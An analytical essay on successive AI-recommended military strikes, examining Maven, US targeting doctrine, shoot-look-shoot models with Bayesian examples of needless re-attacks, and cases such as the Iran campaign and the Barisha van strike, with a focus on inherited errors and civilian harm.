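# Successive AI-recommended strikes and the risk of escalation

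## How a strike is recommended, approved and followed by another

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack. Intelligence staff look for possible targets, planners match weapons to them, and a commander, or an officer acting for the commander, approves each attack. Several militaries now use AI decision support systems in this work. These systems analyse intelligence and propose or rank targets or courses of action, and leave the decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists the Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, along with Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and some Chinese experiments.

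One strike often leads to another. If a missile misses, somebody has to decide whether to fire again. If the explosion sends vehicles out of a building that nobody had been watching, those vehicles become possible targets. The same software that recommended the first strike may then recommend how to respond to the changed scene. Much of the public argument about such systems concerns the single strike, and whether the target was the right one and the officer who approved it had looked properly.

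### The targeting cycle

American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally prepare deliberate targets 72 to 96 hours ahead and write them into an air tasking order, which usually covers one day of flying. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up after the order has gone out, and it follows the same steps, sometimes in minutes. A second strike soon after the first will nearly always be dynamic, because nobody could have scheduled it.

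The steps in a strike are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The American manual for joint operations, *JP 3-60* (2018), describes them in detail, and an invented case shows how they work.

Suppose that, in the find step, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under trees. Staff can pursue the vehicle at once, pass it to the planners who handle deliberate targeting, keep looking, drop it, or add it to the no-strike list. If they pursue it, they next fix it, which means using more sensors to establish what it is and exactly where it is, and estimating how long it will stay exposed. If they conclude that it is a missile launcher, they track it. If the drone loses sight of it behind a ridge, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

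The decision comes in the fourth step, which doctrine also calls "target". Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and present options to whoever has the authority to approve the strike, who may be an officer in an operations centre. If the likely harm to civilians exceeds set criteria, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. After approval, a crew receives the order, confirms that the target is hostile and fires.

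The last step, assess, begins with battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the weapon hit and whether the target still works. The first assessment establishes little more than that the weapon arrived and roughly what it did. Under *JP 3-60*, staff generally do not recommend another attack based on this first assessment, except that after a confirmed miss a commander may authorise a second attempt, depending on the target's priority and the weapons available. The Air Force manual differs slightly for the most fleeting targets, where staff may need a quick assessment to recommend a re-attack quickly.

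In practice, these steps can be shortened or overlap. When an armed drone both finds and strikes a target, *JP 3-60* provides for a "much abbreviated" approval. Air Force staff also usually have about five tasking orders in progress at once: yesterday's is being assessed, today's is being carried out, and three more are at different stages of preparation. Assessment may fall behind, so planners can be writing tomorrow's strikes before they know the results of yesterday's.

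### Where the software stops

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. A decision support system recommends a strike, and a person decides whether to order it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, stated the official position in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

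Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a person formally decides, but object that the software has by then settled which options the person can choose from. In their illustrative case, a system gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system returns a plan with a larger bomb and a revised estimate of harm, and the officers weigh the estimated harm against the chance of losing the target. People decide at each step, but they never see the targets that the system left off the list, and they have little time to rework its estimate of harm.

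The software can also help carry out a decision after a person has made it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define these systems by six functions: taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, automating, sharing, and connecting to older systems. Automating covers the steps that carry out a decision, such as drafting the order and sending it to a unit, so the order reaches the unit faster than it used to.

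### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage, because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main industry partner. The project grew into a platform called the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and the reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In 2024 Central Command's version of the system took in 179 data sources, including satellite and drone imagery, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

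The table lists the software's functions and the human tasks at each step. The functions come from CSIS and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The human tasks come from doctrine, and wartime practice may differ.

| Step | What Maven supplies | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Yellow boxes around possible targets in live video and imagery | Review and validate the labels |
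| Fix | Many kinds of sensor data on one map | Confirm identity and location |
| Track | Live feeds on the same screen | Decide which sensors stay on the target |
| Target | A ranking of available aircraft and weapons, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Check legality and expected harm, choose an option, approve |
| Engage | A channel for the order | Order the strike and fire |
| Assess | Sensor feeds of the result; new target lists drawn from damage reports | Judge the damage, decide whether to strike again |

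Large language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude has since powered Maven's language functions. Users can question the system in ordinary language and ask for possible courses of action. According to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, though this is only one insider's estimate. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and told its contractors to remove the model. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google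 have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would run on Maven.

The last row of the table matters most for successive strikes. Klare writes that after an attack the system can process damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. If so, the results of one strike feed directly into the next recommendations. However, Klare gives no source for the claim and describes no occasion on which the system did this. The closest support in CSIS's account is a vendor's demonstration, described in a March 2026 Palantir blog post, in which an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps.

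The best-known measure of Maven's effect has a similar weakness. In exercises, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, and it does not show how often either group was right.

### The pace in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

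The latest running total, from April, is more than 13,000 targets. Klare takes it from a White House account of 8 April covering the first 38 days, which averages about 340 targets a day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) attributes the same figure to Central Command as of 9 April. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 as the total after one month, which is about a week too early by the White House's dates.

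That total is now well out of date. A ceasefire in April ended the campaign, but strikes resumed. On 12 July, Israel National News' *CENTCOM* (2026) carried a Central Command announcement that it had hit about 140 targets. By 23 July, American forces had attacked on 13 consecutive nights, according to Singh's Reuters report, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (2026). The United States has carried out further strikes since early September without announcing them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) cites. World Israel News' *US, Iran striking each other on a daily basis* (2026) relays an NBC News report that the exchanges had become almost daily by November and that the Pentagon was not acknowledging most of its attacks. Neither the White House nor Central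 Command appears to have published a newer total.

These numbers show the volume of strikes, but not whether one strike led to another. On the planning timetable in Air Force doctrine, most of the thousand targets of the first day must have been on lists before the war began, so few of those strikes can have depended on the result of another. Strikes that led to further strikes are more likely to be found in the later weeks, but the official count is of targets, so three attacks on one bunker might be counted as one.

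No one outside the military knows which of these strikes the software recommended. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Manson that AI tools did the initial screening of incoming data, but he declined to name the tools or their makers. Unnamed people familiar with the operations identified them as Maven and Claude. The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson cautioned that AI may not have generated the first day's thousand targets. AI's role remains unclear even in the American missile strike that hit the primary school in Minab that day.

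AI's role in a strike can take years to become public. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's role was disclosed only in 2026, in Manson's book. The number of other American strikes in Iraq and Syria that the software aided is still classified. Barisha is close to the kind of case at issue because the vehicle was a new target that appeared during another operation, but Shabibi's account does not indicate that the raid itself put the vehicle under suspicion.

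### Re-attack and follow-on strike

An engagement is one use of force against one target, from the decision to the impact. A second strike here means any engagement that follows from an earlier one, and there are two kinds.

A re-attack hits the same target again, usually because someone judges that it survived. In the example of the launcher in the wood, the drone's video after the strike shows the launcher upright with its cab burning. The software keeps it at the top of the list and proposes a second aircraft. Whether a second strike makes sense depends almost wholly on the damage assessment, because a burnt-out launcher can look much like a working one from above.

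A follow-on strike hits a different target, one that the first strike revealed, caused to move or raised on the target list. For example, after a launcher is destroyed, analysts might run the recorded video backwards and see that the launcher came from a warehouse eight kilometres away, which the software now ranks as a probable missile store. The Air Force manual describes tracing a target back to its origin as a way to find "more lucrative targets", and notes its use in Iraq and Afghanistan. The damage assessment matters less here than identifying what the warehouse is, and the main reason for suspecting it is its link to the launcher.

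When this continues, with each strike recommended partly because of those before it, the result is a chain of engagements.

Neither kind is related to "second strike" in nuclear strategy, which means a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Both also differ from a "double tap", a term for repeated strikes on one place that people often use to imply that the attacker waited for rescuers and meant to hit them. A re-attack may also kill rescuers, but the term doesn't imply that the attacker intended to.

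### The argument in five premises

The case for treating successive AI-recommended strikes as a danger of their own runs as follows.

1. The recommendation for the second strike depends on the first: on what it hit, what it revealed, or what the enemy did next.
2. A mistake in the first strike, or in the assessment of it, can therefore carry over into the second recommendation.
3. The approval given for the first strike had a scope (certain targets, a place, a time, certain means, an expected level of harm), and after the strike the situation may no longer fit it.
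4. People who review recommendations in a hurry tend not to notice either problem, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.
5. The adversary responds to the strikes it sees, whatever the attacker intended by them, and may treat the series as a significant widening of the war.

If all five hold, a series of strikes can kill people and escalate a conflict in ways nobody chose, even though a person approved every strike.

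Some of these premises are more secure than others. A re-attack depends on the earlier strike almost by definition, but the official counts don't show how often other strikes do. An error in the first strike may carry over to the second, but a second look can also correct it, which is the purpose of damage assessment. Whether an approval still applies depends on how broadly the commander defined it. Experiments can test the psychological claim about hurried reviewers. A second strike may provoke the adversary more than the first did, even if it hits the right target.

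Without AI, staff using paper maps could still misjudge a launcher, trace it to the wrong warehouse and bomb that as well. Air Force doctrine, in a chapter not specifically about AI, warns that officers caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", and that shortening the decision cycle increases risk. AI may speed up the process and make the recommendations less independent. If one system drafts both from the same data, the second is a poor check on the first. Hawkins, however, says that in the Iran campaign the tools do the first sift of data so that analysts can spend their time on verification. If analysts do use the time that way, errors should be easier to catch than before.

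Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than in whether a human or a machine decides. For a re-attack, the first check is the battle damage assessment.

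## Deciding whether to strike the same target again

An officer deciding whether to strike a target again can err by leaving a working launcher in place or by bombing one that is already destroyed. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have studied this choice since at least the early 1970s under the name "shoot-look-shoot".

Checking whether a target has survived before firing at it again saves weapons. *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, a review of the field (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004), begins with the example of a weapon that destroys its target 90% of the time, and a target so important that a 10% chance of survival is too high. Firing twice raises the chance of destroying it to 99%. Firing once, looking, and firing again only if the target has survived also gives 99%, but uses 1.1 shots on average instead of two.

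That result assumes the damage assessment is never wrong. Jacobs and Gaver (1997) dropped this assumption in *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)* and studied how unreliable assessment affects shooting tactics.

### Updating on an unreliable look

Before anyone looks, the weapon's record gives a starting probability that the target survived. The look then produces a report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. When the report is "still working", the formula is:

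> Probability that the target survived = (*s* × *a*) ÷ (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

Here *s* is the starting probability of survival, *a* is the share of surviving targets that the look reports as still working, and *b* is the share of destroyed targets that it wrongly reports as still working.

Suppose that a strike destroys its target 80% of the time, so *s* is 0.2. The look gives a result of "still working" for 90% of surviving targets and 15% of destroyed ones. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the bottom is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. Staff who follow the look will therefore recommend re-attack after 30% of strikes. The target survived in 60% of those cases (0.18 / 0.30), and in the other 40% the second strike hits a target that was already destroyed.

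If smoke covers the site or the analyst is in a hurry, *b* might rise from 15% to 40%. Staff would then recommend re-attack after half of all strikes, and 64% of those re-attacks would be needless.

| Out of 100 first strikes | Clear view | Smoke or haste |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors reported as working | 18 | 18 |
| Destroyed targets reported as working | 12 | 32 |
| Re-attacks recommended | 30 | 50 |
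| Share of re-attacks that are needless | 40% | 64% |
| Survivors that the look misses | 2 | 2 |

These error rates are invented, but in this example the smoke does not reduce the number of targets destroyed. In both columns, the second strike is aimed at the same 18 survivors and destroys about 14 of them, bringing the total to about 94 out of 100. A commander who counted only destroyed targets would see no difference. The 20 extra strikes all land on wrecks and harm whoever is standing near them.

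Better weapons also raise the share of re-attacks that are needless. If the first strike works 95% of the time and the look is as good as in the clear-view column, staff recommend fewer re-attacks, about 19 in 100, but 76% of them are needless because so few targets survive that false reports of survival outnumber true ones.

The share of needless strikes also grows with each successive strike. If a second look after the re-attack again shows the target as "still working", 55% of third strikes would be needless in the clear-view case and 85% in the smoky case. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each look is independent of the last. A burnt-out launcher that looks intact from above once will probably look intact the next time.

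### How likely is likely enough

In the simplest version of the model, the shooter fires when the expected gain exceeds the weapon's cost. The expected gain is the probability that the target survived, times the probability that the shot will destroy it, times the target's value. If the target is worth 100 units, the weapon costs 10 and the shot works 80% of the time, firing is worthwhile whenever the chance of survival is above 12.5%. With these numbers, the officer should re-attack in both columns of the table, even though most of the re-attacks made in smoke will be wasted.

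The best choice changes when the shooter can take another look at a cost. In one of Glazebrook and Washburn's examples, the target is worth 64. A strong shot costs 8 and works half the time, a weak one costs 3 and works one time in five, and a look costs 8 and is always right. If the chance that the target has survived is below about 23%, the shooter should stop. In a narrow band above that, the shooter should fire one weak shot. On their figures, the shooter should look again before firing if the chance is between about 26% and 47%, and fire without another look if it is higher. The 60% of the clear-view case would fall in the firing range and the 36% of the smoky case in the range for another look. Other costs would move these boundaries, but there is often a middle range where it makes sense to follow a doubtful report with another look.

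A second look also helps a good deal in the worked example. If staff recommend re-attack only after two "still working" reports, and errors in the two looks are independent, needless re-attacks in clear conditions fall from 12 per 100 first strikes to about 2. However, staff miss about 4 surviving targets instead of 2. The gain is smaller in smoke, where 13 needless re-attacks would remain, or more if the same smoke caused errors in both looks.

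Manor and Kress (1997), in *Optimality of the Greedy Shooting Strategy*, modelled a shooter who sometimes gets confirmation of a kill and otherwise gets no feedback, whether the target is alive or dead. They proved that the shooter destroys the most targets on average by always choosing the shot with the largest immediate gain. If the targets are identical, this means firing at the one that has received the fewest shots among those not confirmed dead. A dead target whose kill was not confirmed can therefore be hit again.

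A target that is probably dead can stay at the top of a target list if its value is high enough. Glazebrook and Washburn compare a target worth 1 that is certainly alive with a target worth 4 that has only a 20% chance of being alive. Each shot works half the time and reveals the target's true state, and after each shot there is a 90% chance of getting another. The best policy is to fire first at the target that is probably dead, because the shot will show whether it is still alive, and if it is, the shooter can keep trying to destroy the more valuable target. This is reasonable for interceptors fired into an empty sky, but in a town it would mean dropping a bomb partly to find out whether the last one worked.

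It is unclear whether any fielded system calculates re-attacks this way, but research on the subject is active, and much of it concerns defence against incoming threats. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) treats shoot-look-shoot as part of dynamic weapon-target assignment, the problem of matching weapons to targets as the situation changes. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a language model for this matching in missile defence.

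### What the model leaves out

Glazebrook and Washburn say it is essential to the model that the target "be in one of two states, one of which is desirable and ...": dead or alive. The model has no third state for a target that was never a launcher. If the long vehicle under the trees was a timber lorry, and an accurate look finds that it can still drive, the model will produce a recommendation to hit it again. Likewise, an analyst could have correctly judged that the vehicle at Barisha was destroyed without learning anything about the men inside.

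The model also doesn't account for people who have arrived since the first strike. Neighbours, medics and firefighters may reach the site while staff are deciding whether the target still works. Their presence doesn't affect the recommendation because it doesn't change the probability that the target survived.

Recent work makes the same omission. The basic formula in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) maximises expected damage, which is the value of each target times the probability of hitting it, added up over all targets. Its only constraint is the number of weapons available. The paper is about protecting infrastructure, where the targets are attackers, so leaving bystanders out is easier to defend. If the same formula were applied to buildings in a city, the supply of weapons would be its only limit on a second strike.

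Nobody claims that the formula covers the whole decision, and staff still have to check legality and civilian harm. But the omission matters if officers treat a re-attack as part of the earlier decision and rely on the earlier checks instead of repeating them.

### Adding civilians and the adversary

*Index Policies for Shooting Problems* includes the shooter's own risk of being killed in the payoff, and this risk varies with the policy the shooter follows. Researchers could include civilian harm in a similar way. A second strike would then be justified only at a higher probability that the target survived the first.

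Take the earlier target, worth 100, and a weapon that costs 10 and works 80% of the time. Suppose the expected harm to civilians from a second strike counts as 20, and the adversary's likely reaction as another 20. Both count against the strike whether or not the target was still working.

| Costs counted | Re-attack if the chance of survival exceeds | Clear view (60%) | Smoke or haste (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
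| Weapon only | 12.5% | Fire | Fire |
| Weapon and civilians | 37.5% | Fire | Hold |
| Weapon, civilians and adversary's reaction | 62.5% | Hold | Hold |

Doubt about the target's identity raises the threshold further. If the officers are only 70% sure the vehicle was ever a launcher, the expected gain falls by 30%, and the threshold in the second row rises from 37.5% to about 54%. The people in the vehicle should then also count as possible civilian casualties, which raises the threshold again.

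Many people will object to measuring deaths and missile launchers on one scale, and the law of war does not provide one. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates, and it leaves that comparison to judgement. The probability that the target survived the earlier strike still matters, because striking a target that is already destroyed brings little or no military advantage to weigh against harm to civilians.

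The adversary's reaction is harder to model than civilian harm. When shots have a price but no fixed limit, Glazebrook and Washburn can treat each target separately, which they call the great analytical advantage of that approach. This works only if a strike on one target doesn't affect the others. An adversary may not respond to two strikes but retaliate after a third, so the risk of retaliation from each re-attack depends on every other strike in the series. A program that scores targets one at a time would not account for this, even if it had a figure for the adversary's reaction.

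### Doctrine on re-attack

American doctrine is more cautious than the simplest model. It treats the re-attack recommendation as advice to the commander. Staff base that recommendation on the damage to the target and how well the weapon performed.

The joint manual usually bars re-attacking a target after only a first assessment, but makes an exception for a confirmed miss. Bayes' rule can justify both. If the target had been destroyed, there would almost never be footage of the missile landing in an empty field, so *b* is close to zero and the target has very probably survived. An indistinct shape in the smoke is much weaker evidence of survival, because it could also be a wreck. Waiting for a better assessment means accepting a delay in exchange for a second look.

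The Air Force manual relaxes its rule to allow quick assessments of fleeting targets such as mobile launchers. Speed matters because a launcher that survives may fire within the hour. But the evidence is likely to be worst in the minutes after an explosion, when smoke and dust are thickest, and the worked example suggests that most re-attacks based on a rushed assessment could be needless.

When forces skip the damage check after a strike, as Israeli forces reportedly did for some strikes in Gaza, they can judge whether the target survived only from the weapon's past performance. In the worked example, they would give every target a 20% chance of having survived and could not tell which ones had.

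### What software does in damage assessment

Defense One (2026) lists battle damage assessment as one of Maven's components, alongside command and control and target intelligence. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* includes post-strike assessments and collateral damage estimates among the system's tools. It adds that many of the tools use AI and that the degree of automation varies by task. A damage-assessment tool therefore might not make the assessment itself, and might only display the drone footage and the analyst's form on one screen.

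Less has been published on actual use. TASS's *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*, the Russian state agency's summary of a Washington Post report from March, states that the AI tools evaluate strikes in Iran after they begin. It doesn't describe what the tools measured or who checked the result. In Klare's account, the system reads damage reports written after an attack, which would put the software one step later, working from an assessment that somebody else had made. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that AI's part in the campaign remains unclear. No public record shows a re-attack in Iran that software recommended.

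The war shows how difficult the assessment can be. On 8 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Iran's military "combat ineffective for years to come". Within days the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran retained thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. Hegseth was making a political claim about a whole campaign, not reporting an analyst's finding about one launcher. But the same article describes Iran dispersing its launchers and moving them between sites, which makes a single strike harder to assess. Empty ground after an explosion may mean that the weapon destroyed the launcher or that the launcher had already moved.

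The closest public research on how well software can judge damage is civilian. After earthquakes and floods, researchers train neural networks on satellite images to sort buildings by how badly they are damaged. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the method has spread widely over the past decade, but that the literature defines the task inconsistently. The definition matters for re-attack because a network learns to predict what its training labels record. A network trained to spot collapsed roofs can identify them correctly without showing whether the radar in the basement works.

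*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) addresses another weakness. In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data without being evidence for it. Houses near a flattened house have often been flattened too, so a network could score well after an earthquake by classifying a building from its surroundings. But a precision strike may gut one building and leave the rest of the street intact, and a network relying on the street would classify the gutted building as undamaged and in need of another strike.

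### The case for automating the look

More accurate damage assessment should prevent needless strikes. Suppose software helps analysts recognise 95% of surviving targets and mistake only 5% of destroyed targets for working ones. After 100 first strikes, staff would then recommend 23 re-attacks instead of 30, and 4 of them would be needless instead of 12. They would also miss one surviving target instead of two. Neither the commander nor the people living nearby would have any reason to prefer the old method.

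At 400 strikes a day, roughly the middle of the range that CSIS gave for the Iran campaign, the error rates in the worked example would produce 48 needless recommendations daily with a clear view, 128 with smoke, and 16 with the improved look. Analysts working by hand may be unable to examine 400 sites carefully in a day, so without software, some sites might get only a hurried glance or no assessment at all.

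Speed would also help if it shortened the wait for a good picture. The European Union's Copernicus emergency service already turns satellite images of disasters into damage maps within a few hours. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) proposes doing the analysis in orbit. The satellite would keep a compressed description of the scene from before the event, compare it with the new image and send down the findings instead of the full image. The comparison also keeps the software from counting an old ruin as new damage. The paper considers armed conflict as well as natural disasters, though its stated aim is to direct emergency aid.

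An image taken soon after a strike is unreliable if dust obscures the target. Radar can image a target through smoke, and a second image taken ten minutes later may be clearer, but both help only if the officers are willing to wait for them. Somebody also has to decide how readily the software reports a target as "still working". A unit that has lost people to a launcher it thought it had destroyed will want a setting that misses almost no working targets, and will get more false reports as a result. The setting determines in advance how many wrecks the unit will bomb for each working target it catches.

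It is reasonable to expect this benefit, but no public measurement yet supports it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, contrary to its advocates' claims. That finding concerns the choice of targets, and automated damage assessment might do better. To find out, investigators would have to compare the software's reports with what people later found on the ground, separately for targets that survived and targets that did not. This would give the two error rates, *a* and *b* in the formula, which no military appears to have published for a system in use.

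## Errors that pass from the first strike to the second

Staff identify the target before the first strike, and damage assessment doesn't include checking that identification. If it was wrong and nobody checks it again, the second strike hits the same wrong target.

Misidentification means treating a civilian or friendly person or object as an enemy target. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The figure covers only incidents that harmed civilians, and it doesn't show how many of the mistakes led to a second strike.

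### Independent and inherited errors

Two errors are independent if the first does not make the second more likely. The second is inherited if staff make it because they made the first, for example when they copy the mistaken label "missile launcher" from the old target record into the new request.

Suppose staff identify targets wrongly 5% of the time. If they identify the target again before a second strike, and the errors are independent, both strikes fall on a wrong target 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). If they rely on the first identification, both strikes fall on a wrong target 5% of the time, 20 times as often.

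Many cases will fall in between. In general, the probability that both strikes are wrong is *e* × *c*, where *e* is the error rate of the first identification and *c* is the chance that the second identification repeats an error in the first. The table gives the results for 10,000 targets that staff consider striking twice.

| How staff make the second identification | Chance of repeating an error | Wrong targets struck twice |
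|---|---|---|
| Afresh, with independent errors | 5% | 25 |
| Partly from the same evidence | 50% | 250 |
| By keeping the first label | 100% | 500 |

The 5% is only an illustration. Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). In its early use, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book. People are supposed to check detections before anyone fires, so neither figure is the error rate of actual strikes. If a 40% error rate went unchecked, both strikes would be wrong 16% of the time if the second used a fresh identification and 40% of the time if it inherited the first, only two and a half times as often. Inheriting an identification multiplies the risk most when the first one is usually right, which is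 also when staff have the least reason to repeat the identification.

If staff identified every target again before the second strike, they would mistakenly spare 475 of the 9,500 genuine targets, because the second look would also be wrong 5% of the time. They would also spare 475 wrong targets, so when the two equally reliable looks disagree in this example, either is equally likely to be right.

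A hurried second look that is wrong 20% of the time would do worse, preventing 400 of the 500 mistaken second strikes but also sparing 1,900 genuine targets. When such a look contradicts the first identification, the target is genuine 83% of the time, so an officer might reasonably overrule the second look. Acting on it is still worthwhile if one mistaken strike counts for at least about five times as much as one genuine target spared. That may well be the case when the target is a van with three people in it, but perhaps not when it is a launcher about to fire on a barracks.

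### How an identification outlasts the strike

A mistaken identification can persist after the first strike because nobody rechecks it, because the strike produces misleading evidence, or because people read new evidence as confirmation. These causes often occur together.

A label can stay in a database for years. The American targeting database still classed the school at Minab as a military site, although an analyst had noted changes there as early as 2019, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026). People can also trust a label despite contrary evidence in front of them. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. Crootof notes that the crew shot it down despite data that contradicted the icon, killing 290 people. An analyst who opens a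 target record after a strike may have even less to go on if the record omits the doubts people had when they chose the label.

After a strike, vehicles burn, people run and streets empty, and analysts can mistake these effects for facts about the target. The strike may also destroy evidence that the target was misidentified, such as the timber that would have shown a vehicle to be a timber lorry.

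Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change an estimate. Suppose officers are 70% sure that a van carries fighters, and they see a second flash when a missile hits it. If such a flash is twice as likely from a fighters' van as from a civilian one, they should now be 82% sure. If it is equally likely from either, because a civilian van's fuel tank could also produce it, they should still be 70% sure. People running from the wreck should hardly change the estimate, because almost anyone would run from a burning van.

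Crootof blames confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit one's goals and beliefs, for two American strikes in Afghanistan in which operators took ambiguous information as proof that they had a legitimate target. The October 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and the August 2021 strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. After the 2021 strike, the military claimed that there had been a secondary explosion, one set off by something inside the target. It later admitted that this was wrong, according to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023).

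Seeing no sign of casualties after a strike can also be misleading. American reviewers have treated this as evidence against claims of civilian deaths. One assessment, archived by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars (2022), concerns a strike on a light truck with children in the back. Video showed the children running or walking away. The reviewers also noted that nobody seemed to be treating casualties or dealing with bodies, and called this "highly suggestive" that no civilians had been killed or injured.

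In that case the silence supported what the video already showed. Silence mattered more as evidence in U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022), on a strike on a sedan. According to an early assessment, five men and a child were in the car, but the reviewers could confirm only two men, whom the military had identified as Islamic State fighters. Nobody got out after the strike, and nobody came to treat the wounded or collect the dead. Staff classified the dead as enemies killed in action.

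Another file in the Airwars archive describes secondary explosions that threw debris about a block from the target. Some of it came close to a group of about five civilians, who ran. The reviewers saw no deaths or serious injuries among them, and again cited the lack of any casualty care near the target.

These reviewers were judging past strikes, but officers considering a second strike could reason in the same way. An empty street may mean that the dead man was a fighter with no friends nearby, or that he was a farmer whose neighbours are afraid of another missile. People may also stay away because everyone in the car died at once and there is nobody to treat. How much officers can infer from an empty street depends on how long the drone stayed overhead and whether people usually come out to help at that hour.

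### The van near Barisha

The American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near Barisha on 26 October 2019 is an unusually well-documented case of one attack leading to another. NPR sued the Pentagon for its confidential June 2020 report on the incident and obtained a redacted copy.

American forces had focused most of their surveillance on the compound that night, according to Shabibi. Maven reportedly picked out a van carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat says they were driving home from work at an olive press.

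According to NPR's account of the Pentagon report, troops had fired two volleys near the village to warn civilians to stay indoors, though Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning. At 11:26 p.m., the report says, the troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had fought gunmen moments earlier. The van turned towards the compound, with American ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it.

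At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and then hit the van when it kept going. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver had only two or three seconds to react.

The pilot then judged that secondary explosions were coming from the van and took them as a sign that it carried weapons and explosive devices. The men got out and ran. Estrin's radio report on the same documents, *Documents show flaws in Pentagon's claim that U.S. spared civilians*, says the pilot fired a rocket at them as they fled. Barakat says he was carrying a wounded friend. The attack killed both cousins and blew off Barakat's right hand.

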